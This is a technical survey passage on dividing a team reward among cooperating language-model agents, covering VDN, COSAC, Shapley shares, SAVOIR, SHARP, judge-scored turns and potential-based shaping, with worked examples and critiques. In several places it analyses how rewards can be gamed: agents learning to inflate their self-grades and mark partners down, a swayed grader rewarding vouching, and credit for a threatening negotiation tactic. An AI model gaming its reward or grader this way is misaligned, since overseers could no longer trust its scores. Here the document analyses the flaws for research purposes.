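Replay measures what each message changed, but it needs extra runs, and its credits don't have to add up to the team's reward. Other methods split the team's reward into one part per agent. Some learn the split from runs the trainer already has, while others use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. However, rewarding an agent with its fair share can still teach it to make the team perform worse.

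### Sums and monotonic mixtures

Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN), the method in which Sunehag and colleagues still found a lazy agent, learn a separate score $Q_i$ for each agent's options. The scores have to add up to the team's expected reward:

$$Q_{\text{team}}(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_i Q_i(a_i).$$

Nobody tells the network how much each agent contributed. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then choose its own highest-scoring option, and together these choices have the highest predicted reward. A later method, QMIX, drops the sum but keeps a weaker condition, monotonicity, as Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain. The predicted team reward can be any function of the agents' scores that never falls when one score rises:

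$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

Suppose two coding agents each write half of a program, and each can use an old or a new data format. The team earns 1 if both use the new format and 0 otherwise. VDN can't represent this because it adds the agents' scores. The two cases where the formats differ contain the same four choices as the two cases where they match, so each pair of cases must have the same total. If the mixed cases are worth 0 each and two new halves are worth 1, two old halves would have to be worth −1 instead of 0. QMIX can represent this reward with a team value that is high only when both agents' scores are high.

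Now suppose that two old halves also work together and earn 0.6. The new format is then better for an agent only if its partner uses the new format too. QMIX also fails here, because monotonic mixing requires the ranking of an agent's options to stay the same whatever its partner does.

In a dialogue, the second agent's score can depend on the first half, which it can read before choosing. The sum of the agents' scores can then represent any reward, but the split is no longer unique, because the second agent's score could account for the entire reward. These methods are also harder to apply to language in practice, because they learn from options that recur, and agents rarely write the same message twice (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*).

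### One regression for the whole batch

COSAC, the method Deshmukh and colleagues developed for agents that act in a fixed order, gets around this by sorting messages into categories. On multiple-choice questions, the category is the chosen answer. For free text, a small fixed model turns each message into a list of numbers, and COSAC groups similar messages. It then fits one linear regression to the batch, in which each agent's category adds a fixed amount $\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$ to the predicted reward:

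$$\hat\varphi=(\lambda I+\Psi^{\top}\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^{\top}r.$$

Each row of $\Psi$ marks the categories that occurred in one run, $r$ lists the rewards, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimates small for categories that seldom occur. The credit for agent $k$ has two parts:

$$\hat A_k=\underbrace{\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_k(a'_k)\big]}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{\le k}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{<k}\big]\Big)}_{\text{effect through later agents}}.$$

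COSAC credits an agent for the direct effect of its message and for the message's effect through later agents. The direct effect compares the message with what the agent usually writes at that point. The effect through later agents is the change in their expected contributions after they read the message. Earlier agents don't affect the credit because their messages are the same on both sides of the comparison. To estimate the effect through later agents, COSAC has them write new replies and scores these with the regression, without calling the grader again.

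With enough runs, the regression estimates that a check is worth 0.2 more than an agreement. A Checker that checks half the time therefore gets +0.1 for a check and −0.1 for an agreement. Suppose the Drafter can flag a doubtful step, which raises the chance of a check from 50% to 90%. The flag doesn't change the draft, so its direct effect is zero. If the Drafter flags half of its drafts, the average chance of a check is 70%, and a flag gets a credit of (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.2 = +0.04 for its effect on the Checker.

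In the same example, the sum gives a check +0.1 after every draft, although it should get +0.25 after a wrong draft and nothing after a right one. This matters when checks can do harm. The Checker that repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones should get −0.025 for checking a right draft, but the regression gives it +0.085. More runs won't correct this, because the regression has no term for the combination of draft and check.

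COSAC can add terms for pairs of messages. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a two-agent game that rewards the players when both pick even numbers or both pick odd ones. They measured *regret*, the average shortfall from the best possible reward during training. With only separate terms for each agent, COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of MA-GRPO, the shared-reward method that Chen and colleagues call MAGRPO. Adding pair terms lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084. However, the number of pair terms grows quickly with the number of agents and categories.

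In larger simulated games, MA-GRPO did slightly better than COSAC with two agents, but COSAC took a growing lead as team size increased. With ten agents, the average regret was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for MA-GRPO.

In their first language-model experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues trained teams of four small Qwen3 models on ten science questions, rewarding them for agreeing on the right answer. COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of MA-GRPO, the best of the other methods without a critic (0.279 against 0.337). When the reward counted individual correct answers, the gap shrank to about 7%, and MA-GRPO finished training with a slightly higher reward. In a coding team of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MA-GRPO's over ten tasks. One task accounts for 81% of that reduction, and without it COSAC's regret was 24% lower. The two methods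 reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC used a learning rate four times its default to make up for its smaller advantages, so its faster learning may not come entirely from better credit assignment.

### The Shapley value

A regression divides the reward according to patterns in past runs. Lloyd Shapley's formula from 1953 asks instead what every possible smaller team would have earned. Let $v(S)$ be the expected reward of a team that contains only the agents in $S$, called a *coalition*. Imagine that $n$ agents join an empty team one at a time. If $B_\sigma$ is the group already present when agent $i$ arrives in order $\sigma$, the agent's Shapley value is what it adds on arrival, averaged over all $n!$ possible orders:

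$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big[v\big(B_\sigma\text{ with }i\big)-v\big(B_\sigma\big)\Big].$$

Four conditions single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns beyond an empty one.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the reward is the sum of two scores, each agent's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

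Suppose this time that the Checker alone answers correctly 50% of the time. The Drafter alone is right 60% of the time, and the two together 80% when the Checker always checks. The Drafter adds 0.6 if it arrives first and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The Checker adds 0.5 or 0.2, for a share of 0.35. The shares sum to the team's reward of 0.8. *Removal credit*, what the team loses when one agent leaves, counts only the case where that agent arrives last. It gives the Drafter 0.3 and the Checker 0.2, which leaves 0.3 of the reward unassigned.

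Two harder cases separate the rules further:

| Case | Drafter alone | Checker alone | Both | Removal credit (Drafter, Checker) | Shapley share (Drafter, Checker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the usual team | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| either agent suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When two agents both solve a problem that either could have solved alone, removal credit gives them nothing. When both are needed to earn a reward of 1, it gives each agent 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value gives each agent half the reward in both cases. The total is then correct, but a developer who sees only the shares can't tell whether the agents are redundant or both necessary.

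The Shapley value splits the credit for duplicated work equally among the agents that did it. Yang and colleagues say that duplicated work earns almost no Shapley credit, but this is true of removal credit instead.

### A dialogue with a speaker missing

To compute $v(S)$, a trainer has to decide what happens when an absent agent's turn comes. In StarCraft, Li and colleagues replace an absent unit's action with a default one and estimate the result with a learned critic, but a conversation has no obvious default.

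*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among one speaker's utterances in role-played social situations. For each coalition, or subset of those utterances, the method keeps the chosen utterances and the partner's replies to them, deletes the rest, and continues the dialogue from there. In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her third message, "How about this: I'll finish in five minutes", refines the offer in her second. If the trainer deletes the second message, the third refines an offer that is no longer in the transcript, so the score partly measures how well a model handles a broken dialogue.

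Yang and colleagues propose a cleaner procedure. The trainer replays the original run up to the absent agent's first turn. From there, the remaining agents write new messages and a stand-in takes the absent agent's turns. The credit depends on the stand-in, which might stay silent or be a frozen reference model. In the two-agent example, the Checker adds 0.2 to the Drafter's work if its stand-in always agrees, but only 0.1 if the stand-in checks half the time.

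Yang and colleagues propose using Shapley shares only for successful runs, because a failed run has no reward to divide. They have not yet reported experiments. For failed runs, a judge looks for the first message that put the run off course, and training then favors a corrected version over the original. They suggest finding that message by binary search, which needs few judgments even in long runs. But the search works only if the judge never returns to a verdict of "on track" after an error. If a team makes an error, repairs it and then makes another, the search could find the wrong error, although the proposal is meant to reward repairs.

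*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a method called SHARP in training. One model, Qwen3-8B, serves as both the planner and the workers that search the web or run code for it. A worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus a small bonus for valid tool calls. To find the credit, the trainer masks the worker's output, lets the planner answer without it, and subtracts that result from the original one. In one example, the task was to find what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The worker found the correct figure, 92%, but the planner guessed 85% without it, so the worker's credit was +1.

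SHARP's name refers to Shapley, but the method assigns removal credit, since it considers a single smaller team instead of averaging over several. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, 5.7% higher than the 30.81 averaged by MATPO, a similar team trained on the shared result. The paper's reported gain of 14.05% over multi-agent methods is relative to the average of four methods, one of them untrained. Computing the credits roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

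After training, 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The other 83% made no difference to the result when masked. Some of those workers were probably idle, and others may have done good work that the team could have managed without, but removal credit doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Too many coalitions

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, so three agents have eight and ten have 1,024. If each utterance counts as a player, a speaker with 16 utterances has 65,536 coalitions.

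SAVOIR samples some of the coalitions and computes the shares with a weighted regression called KernelSHAP, which gives most of the weight to very small and very large coalitions. The regression resembles COSAC's, but it is fitted to trial coalitions instead of past runs. For a dialogue of $n$ utterances, SAVOIR samples $12n+2$ coalitions, up to a maximum of 200, and the trainer continues the dialogue twice from each one. The formula gives 194 coalitions for 16 utterances, though Feng and colleagues report 98. If the formula is right, a dialogue of that length needs 388 continuations.

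This computation happens only once. A separate reward model learns to predict an utterance's share from the dialogue so far, and then scores utterances during training. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling random orders of arrival instead, which needs about $n$ evaluations per order.

Sampling error remains even when there are few coalitions. With two agents, the Shapley shares differ by the same amount as the agents' solo scores, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Pass-or-fail results vary so much that distinguishing this difference from chance takes about 200 solo runs of each agent. Two continuations per coalition can therefore give only a rough ranking, though the reward model may average out some of the noise across dialogues.

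SAVOIR's trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goal in 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner. Sotopia-RL, which has a language model assign the credit (see the next section), scored 6.68. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, the scores were closer, at 6.64 for SAVOIR and 6.54 for Sotopia-RL. Feng and colleagues also report 6.96 for a version that keeps the Shapley formula but uses the final outcome of the original dialogue as the value of every coalition. As described, that version can't produce informative shares, because no utterance adds anything if every coalition has the same value. It isn't clear where the improvement came from.

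SAVOIR's final scores also don't add up to the dialogue's total gain. Mia's four messages have shares of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which sum to the 3 points by which the full dialogue beats a fresh start. Feng and colleagues then rescale the shares so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10. Mia's last message scores 0 even though it helped a little. In a dialogue where every message did harm, the least harmful one would score 10. The rescaled scores rank messages within a dialogue but no longer show whether the dialogue went well.

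### Charging wrong claims to their author

When a team's output is a list of claims, scoring a coalition takes very little extra computation, because the trainer can delete the other members' claims and score the shorter list. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on an auditing task in which copies of Qwen3.5-4B search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. The team submits every pair that any member reports.

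He and colleagues illustrate the credit with one run that had four real contradictions to find. The team's score rises by 0.25 for each correct claim and falls by 0.0625 for each wrong one. The last column adds removal credit for comparison:

| Member | Claims | Own score | Team reward | Shapley share | Removal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two correct | +0.500 | +0.250 | +0.375 | +0.250 |
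| 2 | one correct, also found by member 1; one wrong | +0.188 | +0.250 | +0.063 | −0.063 |
| 3 | three wrong | −0.188 | +0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

The shared reward gives member 3 as much as the members that found something. The Shapley value deducts each wrong claim from the reward of the member that made it, and splits the credit for the duplicated finding between the members that reported it. This only weakens the incentive to copy, although He and colleagues conclude that it removes it. If member 2 copied its correct claim, the copy still earned it 0.125, taken from member 1's share, while silence would have earned it nothing.

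Deleting a member's claims also misses some of that member's influence. If one member's message led another to find a contradiction, that finding stays on the list when the trainer deletes the first member's claims. He and colleagues therefore pass half of each positive share on to the members whose messages the finder cited. In a version of the task where each member could open only some of the documents, the shares worked about as well without this transfer.

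In the main experiment the reward was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of reported pairs that are real, with *recall*, the share of real contradictions that the team found. These are the results on new documents after 40 training steps, for teams of four:

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| shared team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
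| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

In teams of eight, Shapley credit still raised precision from 33.9% to 49.7%, but F1 rose only from 19.5% to 20.1%.

F1 itself does little to discourage guessing when a team finds few contradictions. With $h$ correct claims among $r$ reported and $t$ contradictions to find, F1 is $2h/(r+t)$. Adding a claim that is correct with probability $q$ raises the expected score whenever

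$$q>\frac{h}{r+t}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At an F1 of 10.5%, a claim needs only a 5% chance of being right to raise the expected score. Part of the fall in precision under the shared reward may therefore come from the reward encouraging unlikely claims. Shapley shares are, if anything, more lenient, because they also score each member in smaller teams, where F1 and this threshold tend to be lower. So the rise in precision under Shapley shares probably comes from less noisy credit rather than a stricter incentive.

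Other rewards in the same study show that dividing a reward fairly does not fix flaws in the reward itself. One of them counted a contradiction as found if any reported pair contained the edited passage, and it did not penalize wrong pairs, so it rewarded long lists. Shapley credit accurately measured each agent's contribution to this score, but the number of claims per run still rose from 2.1 to 17.7 and precision fell from 33% to 12%. A penalty for wrong claims reversed this trend but also suppressed correct findings.

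### When a fair share is a bad incentive

Difference rewards subtract something that an agent can't affect, so they are factored and leave its preferences alone. A Shapley share also contains the agent's results in smaller teams, which the agent can affect. For the Drafter,

$$\phi_D=\tfrac12\,v(\{D\})+\tfrac12\big(v(\{D,C\})-v(\{C\})\big).$$

Its own drafts have no influence on $v(\{C\})$, but they determine $v(\{D\})$. Suppose it can switch to terse drafts, which are right 72% of the time instead of 60% but hard to check, so that the team succeeds 75% of the time instead of 80%:

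| Drafts | Drafter alone | Team | Removal credit | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to check | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.450 |
| terse | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.485 |

The shared reward and removal credit both favour drafts that are easy to check, but the Shapley share favours terse drafts, because half of it depends on how the Drafter does without a Checker. In a team of $n$ agents, the comparison between the full team with and without the agent has a weight of only $1/n$, and the rest of the share depends on how the agent would do in smaller teams that nobody plans to use.

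Whether this problem arises depends on what replaces an absent action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the reward among a single agent's actions and proves that its method preserves the best policy. In training, the method replaces an absent action with a new one drawn from the agent's current policy, and redraws later actions if the situation changes. Applied to a team, this makes a smaller coalition the same team with some messages rewritten, so no agent earns credit for doing well alone. For the Drafter and Checker, if the Checker checks half the time, a right draft gets an average credit of +0.3 and a wrong one −0.45, the same as with replay. The Checker's average credit has the same sign as with replay but is half as large.

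Fair shares also bring back the free-riding problem from economics. When checking raises the team's result from 0.6 to 0.8, the Checker's Shapley share rises only from 0.25 to 0.35. This gain of 0.1 is no more than it would get from an equal split, so the earlier penalty of 0.15 per check would again stop it from checking. Its removal credit rises by the full 0.2, which is more than the penalty.

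When either agent can solve the task alone, removal credit is also the better guide to further effort, because a second solution adds nothing to the team's reward. Each agent gets 0 credit while both solve the task, but this need not make both stop, because once one stops, the other's credit rises to 1. If both stop at the same step, either can recover the whole reward by starting again. The Shapley value continues to reward both agents for solving the task, which wastes effort but protects the team if one later fails.

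SHARP's planner has a different incentive problem. Its bonus is proportional to the average positive credit of its workers, so it receives more when its plan depends more heavily on them. Suppose one plan succeeds 80% of the time and would still succeed 70% of the time without its only worker. Another succeeds 75% of the time, but only 20% without its worker. If the results with and without the worker are independent, the average positive credit is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the first plan and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 for the second. With a bonus equal to that credit, training favours the second plan, even though it fails more often.

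Like counterfactual credit, Shapley shares pass on any flaw in the score. With the swayed grader, vouching for drafts gives the Checker a share of 0.40, while real checks give it 0.35. SAVOIR credits whatever helps a speaker reach its own goal. In one of its examples, a buyer whose private goal is any price below $500 threatens to walk away unless the seller accepts $480. Feng and colleagues praise the reward model for recognizing the tactic.

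## Scoring each turn with a judge or a learned critic

Having a model read the dialogue and score every turn takes less compute than replay. The model can be an outside judge, one of the agents, or a critic trained to predict the final reward. None of these methods tests what would have happened if the turn had been different. Zhang therefore treats the scores as predictions of credit until someone has calibrated them against replays or similar interventions.

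### A judge that knows the ending

SOTOPIA is a collection of role-played social tasks in which two agents each have a private goal. After a dialogue, GPT-4o rates how well an agent reached its goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, turn this one rating $G$ into a reward for each utterance. GPT-4o reads the finished dialogue $\tau$ and gives utterance $a_t$ an attribution score $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

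$$r_t = G\cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau).$$

If a dialogue is rated 8 and an utterance has an attribution score of 0.5, that utterance gets a reward of 4. GPT-4o scores the utterances in the same way for two other aims, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. Each utterance's final reward is the average over the three aims. A smaller reward model learns to predict each utterance's reward from the dialogue up to that point, and GRPO trains the agent on these predictions, one utterance at a time.

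These are the goal ratings on 14 hard scenarios, all with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| imitation of GPT-4o only | 6.76 |
| every utterance gets the full rating | 5.61 |
| one chosen utterance gets the full rating | 6.64 |
| utterances get shares that add up to the rating | 6.74 |
| each utterance gets its own score (direct attribution) | 7.21 |
| direct attribution for all three aims | 7.81 |

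The rise from 6.74 to 7.21 comes from having the judge score each utterance independently instead of dividing a fixed total among the utterances. Dividing a fixed total had brought no improvement over imitation.

The 5.61 result tests a kind of critic, not shared rewards themselves. The critic is a reward model that learns to predict the full rating from each utterance and the dialogue before it. The poor result suggests that it could hardly tell good utterances from bad ones. Applying the rating directly to the agent's own fresh runs, as in the first section, might have worked better.

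Human raters confirmed only part of the gain. Direct attribution for the goal alone scored higher than an earlier self-training method with both GPT-4o (7.21 versus 6.84) and human raters (5.80 versus 5.41). Adding the other two aims raised GPT-4o's rating by another 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent did not game its judge, partly because the gains also appeared with other evaluator models and other partners. The human ratings suggest that most of the gain from the other two aims comes from something language models rate more highly than people do.

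The trained agent scored 7.81 when the judge knew how the dialogue ended before labelling each utterance, and 6.69 when the judge saw only the preceding dialogue. Labels from different language models correlated at more than 0.7, but judges can agree because they share a bias.

The printed formula for combining the aims also has a possible flaw. It rescales the scores for each aim so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the trainer does this within each dialogue, as the formula's index suggests, the rating cancels:

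$$\frac{G\mathcal{A}_t-G\mathcal{A}_{\min}}{G\mathcal{A}_{\max}-G\mathcal{A}_{\min}}=\frac{\mathcal{A}_t-\mathcal{A}_{\min}}{\mathcal{A}_{\max}-\mathcal{A}_{\min}}.$$

The best utterance of a failed dialogue would then receive as much credit as the best utterance of a successful one. SAVOIR's rescaled shares have the same problem. Rescaling over the whole dataset would avoid it.

### Shares of a fixed total

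Making the shares add up to the final reward keeps any turn from earning more than the team did, but it also makes the size of a share depend on the number of turns. Suppose again that a run where the Checker just agrees takes 2 turns and succeeds 60% of the time, while a run with a check takes 4 turns and succeeds 80% of the time. With equal shares, the Checker's first message earns on average 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30 if it agrees and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20 if it starts a check, so training favours agreement even though checking succeeds more often.

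Adding the shares of later turns to each turn's credit doesn't fix this. Agreement still earns 0.30, but starting a check now earns 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60, because the draft before it gets a smaller share of the reward in a longer dialogue. Checking would earn more than agreeing even if it lowered the success rate to 50%. This dependence on length may be one reason direct attribution did better in Sotopia-RL, although Yu and colleagues explain the result by the judge's greater freedom.

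Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, infer the shares from outcomes instead of asking a judge. They train a copy of the language model, $\pi_\phi$, so that the total of the following scores predicts whether a dialogue succeeds:

$$\mathcal{R}^k=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^{k,t}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{k,t}\mid\cdot)}.$$

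The sum runs over the tokens $y^{k,t}$ of turn $k$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A turn scores high if the copy assigns the turn's text a higher probability than the reference does. One version of the method uses these scores as rewards, and another converts them into shares of the final reward.

The tests covered maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice, with a language model playing the user. The method did better than the final reward alone and better than a 14-billion-parameter judge. In one tutoring dialogue, the turn scores singled out an early clarifying question after about 20 updates, while the scores of single tokens kept fluctuating. The second version also depends on length, so a team using it would need to check whether its dialogues were getting shorter.

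### Agents that grade themselves and each other

SEPO, the companion to CCPO from the same paper, keeps an exact grader in charge. It scores the Solver's final answer as $R=+1$ or $-1$. The Thinker and the Solver then each grade their own contribution and the other's on a fixed scale. If $p_i^{\text{self}}$ is agent $i$'s grade for itself and $p_j^{\text{peer}}$ is the other agent's grade for it, the combined score and the agent's weight are

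$$s_i=\eta\,p_i^{\text{self}}+(1-\eta)\,p_j^{\text{peer}},\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i}{s_1+s_2+\epsilon}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The bonus $b_i$ is the agent's weight minus its average weight over the group of runs on the same problem. The reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+0.2\,b_i & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -1-0.2\,b_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A large contribution therefore receives more credit after a success and more blame after a failure. Since $b_i$ lies between −1 and 1, every success receives at least 0.8 and every failure at most −0.8, whatever the agents write about each other.

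GRPO's normalization can remove this protection when all the runs in a group have the same outcome, because the grades alone then determine the update. Suppose all four runs in a group succeed, and the Thinker's weight is 0.5 in the first three and 0.6 in the fourth. Its rewards are 0.995 in the first three and 1.015 in the fourth, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. After normalization, the fourth run has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58, the same as if the fourth had been the only success.

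If the update also includes the tokens in which the agents write their grades, an agent that usually succeeds learns to praise itself and mark its partner down. Once both agents always give the same extreme grades, their weights no longer vary and SEPO works like an ordinary shared reward. Leaving the grades out of the update could prevent this, although the agents could still learn to write work that earns high grades.

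With GSPO, SEPO beat the shared reward in six of the 15 comparisons across the three teams and five tests mentioned earlier, lost in three and tied in six. Its largest gain was 10 points on AMC23, or four problems. On MATH500, it gained 1.4, 0 and 0.2 points with the three teams. On MinervaMath, it scored 1.4 and 2.6 points lower than the shared reward with two of the teams. Li and colleagues warn that self and peer scores can be noisy or exploitable.

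### Separate values for turns and tokens

When a critic scores a turn, the turn's credit is the change in the critic's predicted reward from before the turn to after it. If the predictions were perfect, this credit would match the credit from replay.

VETTA, a method from October 2026, uses two sets of predictions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, give one critic network two outputs. The first predicts the future reward before each turn, and the second does so before each token. Both produce advantages with the usual PPO procedure, which compares the rewards and later predictions with the current prediction. The credit for token $j$ of turn $k$ is

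$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\Big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\Big),$$

where the bar marks the average over the turn's tokens. For example, if a turn has an advantage of +0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the token average is 0.2. With $\alpha=1$, the tokens receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which again average 0.3. The token critic can shift credit within a message but can't change whether the message as a whole gains or loses.

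That separation mattered on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with the formula succeeded on 72.8% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when the trainer simply added the two advantages. Agents trained on turn credit alone reached 59.8% when the credit came from the same kind of two-output critic and 68.0% when it came from a critic trained only on turns. That 8.2-point gap is larger than many of the gains in such tables, so a single training run can't settle small differences.

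Most of the benefit may come from the turn values. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulator, VETTA's 7-billion-parameter agent reached 95.5%, compared with 94.3% for an earlier method that used only turn values and 77.6% for GRPO. VETTA's critic used only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which cut the critic's computing time by roughly 90% and gave better results than using all 28.

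All four of VETTA's benchmarks involve a single agent. In a team, the critic must also predict what the partners will write, and its predictions go out of date whenever a partner improves. Wang and colleagues say that critics learn slowly in conversation partly because users are unpredictable. Chen, Sun and colleagues compared a small critic with replay and found that the critic ranked alternative plans poorly.

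VETTA's turn values also discount future rewards by 5% per turn. If checking a draft that looks correct adds two turns and raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, its discounted value is 0.95 × 0.95² = 0.86, less than the 0.90 for agreeing. A discount rate that works for one agent in a simulator could therefore train a Checker to skip worthwhile checks.

### When the visible progress falls on one turn

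A trainer could avoid both judges and critics by checking which turns make visible progress. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (September 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a single agent looks up orders and edits a shop's database. A program scored each run by how much of the required database change the agent had made. The researchers then gave the run's advantage either to every turn or only to turns that moved the database towards the goal.

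In 98% of runs, all the visible progress came in one turn. The agent looked up the customer, the order and the replacement product, then made its changes in a final write. The lookups didn't change the database, so they received no credit from the progress signal. But in every successful run, the final write used IDs from the lookups. The successful runs took five to eight tool calls, so crediting only one turn left most of the necessary work untrained.

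After one update, the agent trained with credit spread evenly across turns scored 0.563 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.522 for the untrained agent. Crediting only the progress turn resulted in a score of 0.510. Giving the same credit to a random turn instead resulted in 0.513 in the four training runs that included this test, so choosing the right turn had no measurable benefit. Spreading credit evenly also increased the total credit, but a later test on another benchmark held the total fixed. In that test, crediting one turn still led to a success rate 4.8 points lower than crediting all turns, and extending the credit to every tool call eliminated the difference.

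This result also applies to dialogue when the progress signal tracks changes in a draft. Suppose the Checker points out an error and the Drafter then corrects it. The draft improves only on the Drafter's turn, so the Drafter would get all the credit. If the agents are separate models, a Checker that only comments would never receive credit and would learn nothing from the final reward. A team with one agent that searches and another that writes would have the same problem.

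It carries over less well to a judge that reads the messages, because such a judge can detect that the objection led to the correction. In a simulation from the same study, concentrated credit beat even credit only when the signal revealed about 80% of the necessary steps. A good judge might reveal that many, but when the researchers gave a smaller model's trainer the correct answers about which lookups were needed, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. The main comparisons also cover only the first policy update, so they don't show what happens over a whole training run.

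The study's random-turn control could also test judges. A developer can shuffle the judge's scores among the turns of each dialogue and train a second model on the shuffled scores. If the second model learns as well as the first, the judge's choice of turns isn't improving training.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Adding a score to each turn usually changes what the agent should do. When the Drafter is right 95% of the time, a Checker that sometimes spoils correct drafts can lower the success rate by about 2 percentage points with each check, but a bonus of 0.05 per check would still give checking the higher expected reward. Yi and Song (2026) prove more generally in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for an action such as checking or revising can change the best policy.

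Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never does. Let $\Phi(h)$, the *potential*, be any score for the dialogue so far. The bonus for a turn that takes the dialogue from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t).$$

For a dialogue with a fixed maximum length, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the conditions: the potential must be bounded, $\gamma$ must equal the discount on the ordinary reward, and the potential must be zero at the end. With no discounting, the bonuses from turn $t$ onwards then add up to

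$$\sum_{k\ge t}F_k=\Phi(h_{\text{end}})-\Phi(h_t)=-\Phi(h_t).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. The remaining term depends only on the dialogue before the agent writes its message, so it is the same whichever message the agent writes. Lower rewards on later turns offset anything a message gains from a high score.

Suppose a judge estimates the team's chance of success as 0.7 at the start and 0.5 after the draft, and the team then succeeds. The Drafter's turn earns 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the Checker's final turn earns 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The Drafter's total from its turn onwards is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is the team's reward of 1 minus 0.7. The Checker's total is 0.5, which is the same reward minus 0.5. The judge's estimates therefore act as baselines, so even wrong estimates don't change what training favours.

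If the trainer adds up the bonuses over the whole run and applies GRPO, the bonuses have no effect. Their total is $-\Phi$ of the question, which is the same for every run in the group, so subtracting the group average removes it.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary in general. Any other kind of bonus makes a worse policy look best in some tasks.

### Why most turn scores don't qualify

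Judges usually score how good each message is and never subtract those points later. Sotopia-RL's scores work this way, so the agent with the highest total score may not be the one that best reaches its goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs. For example, a dialogue could drag on because each polite message adds to the score. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that, with rewards like these, bad outputs from a language model can change which policy is best. It recommends having the model score the state of the task and rewarding only the changes in that score.

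SEPO's cap protects individual runs but doesn't meet the condition either, because a strategy that succeeds slightly less often could still earn a higher average reward by getting better grades.

Some methods reward differences in potential but don't return the potential to zero at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines the potential as a model's rating of the reasoning so far, with zero for the question. Over a whole response, the differences add up to the rating of the finished text, so the agent receives a bonus for reasoning that the rating model scores highly. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but the proof above requires a potential of zero at the end.

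Other methods treat the difference itself as the credit. *TreeHCA* (2026) scores a turn by how much it raises the probability of the known correct answer, and uses low scores to find points where the agent should try alternatives. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of runs that pass through the same state, then uses the change in potential at each step as part of the advantage. Such credit is only as accurate as the estimates, because it no longer includes what happens after the turn.

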